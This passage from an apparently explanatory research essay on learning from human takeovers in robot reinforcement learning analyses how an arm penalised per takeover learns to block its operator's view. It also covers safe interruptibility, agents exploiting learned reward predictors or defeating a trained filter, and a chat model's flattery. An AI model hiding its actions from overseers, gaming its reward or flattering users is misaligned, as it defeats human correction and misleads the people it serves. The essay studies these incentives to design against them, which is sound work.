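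The network that only imitated Go experts was always trained to match their moves, while Master started from human games and could improve on them through self-play. Q-OIL combines the two approaches, with a bonus that fades as takeovers become rare and a mild imitation term that remains. Preference training for chat models also applies a lasting constraint, but its penalty keeps the new model close to the original model rather than to a person.

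Hints that fade are suited to correcting a system's method, but a correction to its goal needs to last. Suppose a robot arm's reward ignores scratches on the table, and a person keeps steering the arm away from the surface. Once the hint fades, the arm will be free to scratch the table again, so the person would have to keep intervening or get someone to change the reward.

### When a correction spreads

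None of the four views fully accounts for corrections that change more than the fault they target, as when safety training weakened some chat models' reasoning. These wider effects can also be useful. Teegavarapu and colleagues note that their bonus also applies in situations similar to those where people intervened, which lets the arm explore beyond the exact steps it was shown.

A loss of this kind can occur even when the human was right, so it differs from the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe. A lower score after correction is therefore poor evidence that the human's knowledge had reached its limit. The losses also varied greatly with the training examples, so correction as such does not cause them.

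### The reason to escape

MIRI's concern also arises on a small scale when choosing a robot's training signal. Suppose an arm loads a dishwasher and earns a reward of 1 when all the plates are in, with a discount factor of 0.99. It can finish in 50 steps by working gently, or in 40 by working roughly and chipping some plates. It can also finish in 42 steps by working roughly while its elbow blocks the operator's view. She takes over in 2% of the gentle attempts and 40% of the rough ones, but never when her view is blocked. For simplicity, a takeover takes no time, and each penalty is 1 with no discount.

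| Training signal | Gentle | Rough | Rough, view blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward, ignoring takeovers | 0.61 | **0.67** | 0.66 |
| Task reward minus a penalty for each takeover | 0.59 | 0.27 | **0.66** |
| Task reward minus a penalty for whatever she would object to if she saw it | **0.59** | 0.27 | 0.26 or less |

The highest figure in each row shows what the arm would learn. If it ignores takeovers, it gains nothing by blocking her view, but it also learns nothing from her objections and keeps chipping plates. If it receives a penalty for each takeover, it gains by being gentle but gains more by blocking her view. In a test without the option to block her view, the arm would have learned exactly what she wanted, and the penalty would have looked like a success.

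A learning rule that ignores interruptions, such as Q-learning, would still favour blocking the view if it were trained with RLIF's penalty. Q-learning ignores interruptions in the model that Langlois and Everitt use because the reward there depends only on the situation and the action carried out. RLIF's penalty depends on whether a person takes over, so takeovers would affect learning through the reward.

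### Separate signals for separate lessons

A takeover shows a robot arm what the person did and that she stepped in. Q-OIL's design suggests how the arm can learn from her actions without gaining a reason to avoid takeovers. Its task critic values each step as if the arm's own policy will choose the next action, even where a person was in control. Safe Sarsa and Virtual Sarsa become indifferent to interruptions in the same way. A separate critic adds the bonus for the person's steps without passing it back to the step before. In principle, then, the arm has no reason to prevent or provoke a takeover.

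This is an inference from the equations, and no experiment has yet confirmed it. Teegavarapu and colleagues introduced the second critic to keep learning stable, and their tabletop tasks gave the arm no way to block the operator. An arm with cameras and neural networks also does not meet the conditions of the proofs of indifference.

Q-OIL also relies on a task reward to show that the arm's own behaviour was bad. In the dishwasher example, that reward favours rough handling, so the arm would drift back to it as the bonus faded. To fix this, the designer has to use the operator's intervention to change the reward.

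As the last row of the table shows, such a reward would need to penalise rough handling whether or not anyone takes over, so that the arm gains nothing by hiding. Christiano's version of this idea is an agent that rates each possible action by predicting how happy the overseer would say she would be if it took that action. Blocking her view would itself score badly, because she would object to that too.

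Luo and colleagues mention a navigation robot, built by Kahn and colleagues, that learned to predict where a user would halt it and then avoided those places. Such a predictor can rate a spot highly because the user cannot see the robot there and so does not halt it. To learn what people would object to, a designer has to show them complete recordings, including moments the operator missed.

A learned predictor also makes mistakes, and an agent that earns reward from it has an incentive to find them, as in Langlois and Everitt's example of an agent that defeated a trained filter. An agent that influences what people see can also influence what they object to, as Armstrong's valet illustrates. Silver and Sutton's proposal is vulnerable to the same problem, since a system can raise a user's reported satisfaction by pleasing her rather than serving her well, as GPT-4o's flattery showed. Silver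 and Sutton hope that people can correct a faulty reward gradually, before it does much damage, but they say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. They also acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

So far, researchers have shown in separate experiments that learning systems can leave an off switch alone and that they can learn from their operators. In Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa didn't interfere with the switch, but the task gave them nothing useful to learn from being stopped. The robot arms learned from their operators but had no switch to disable.
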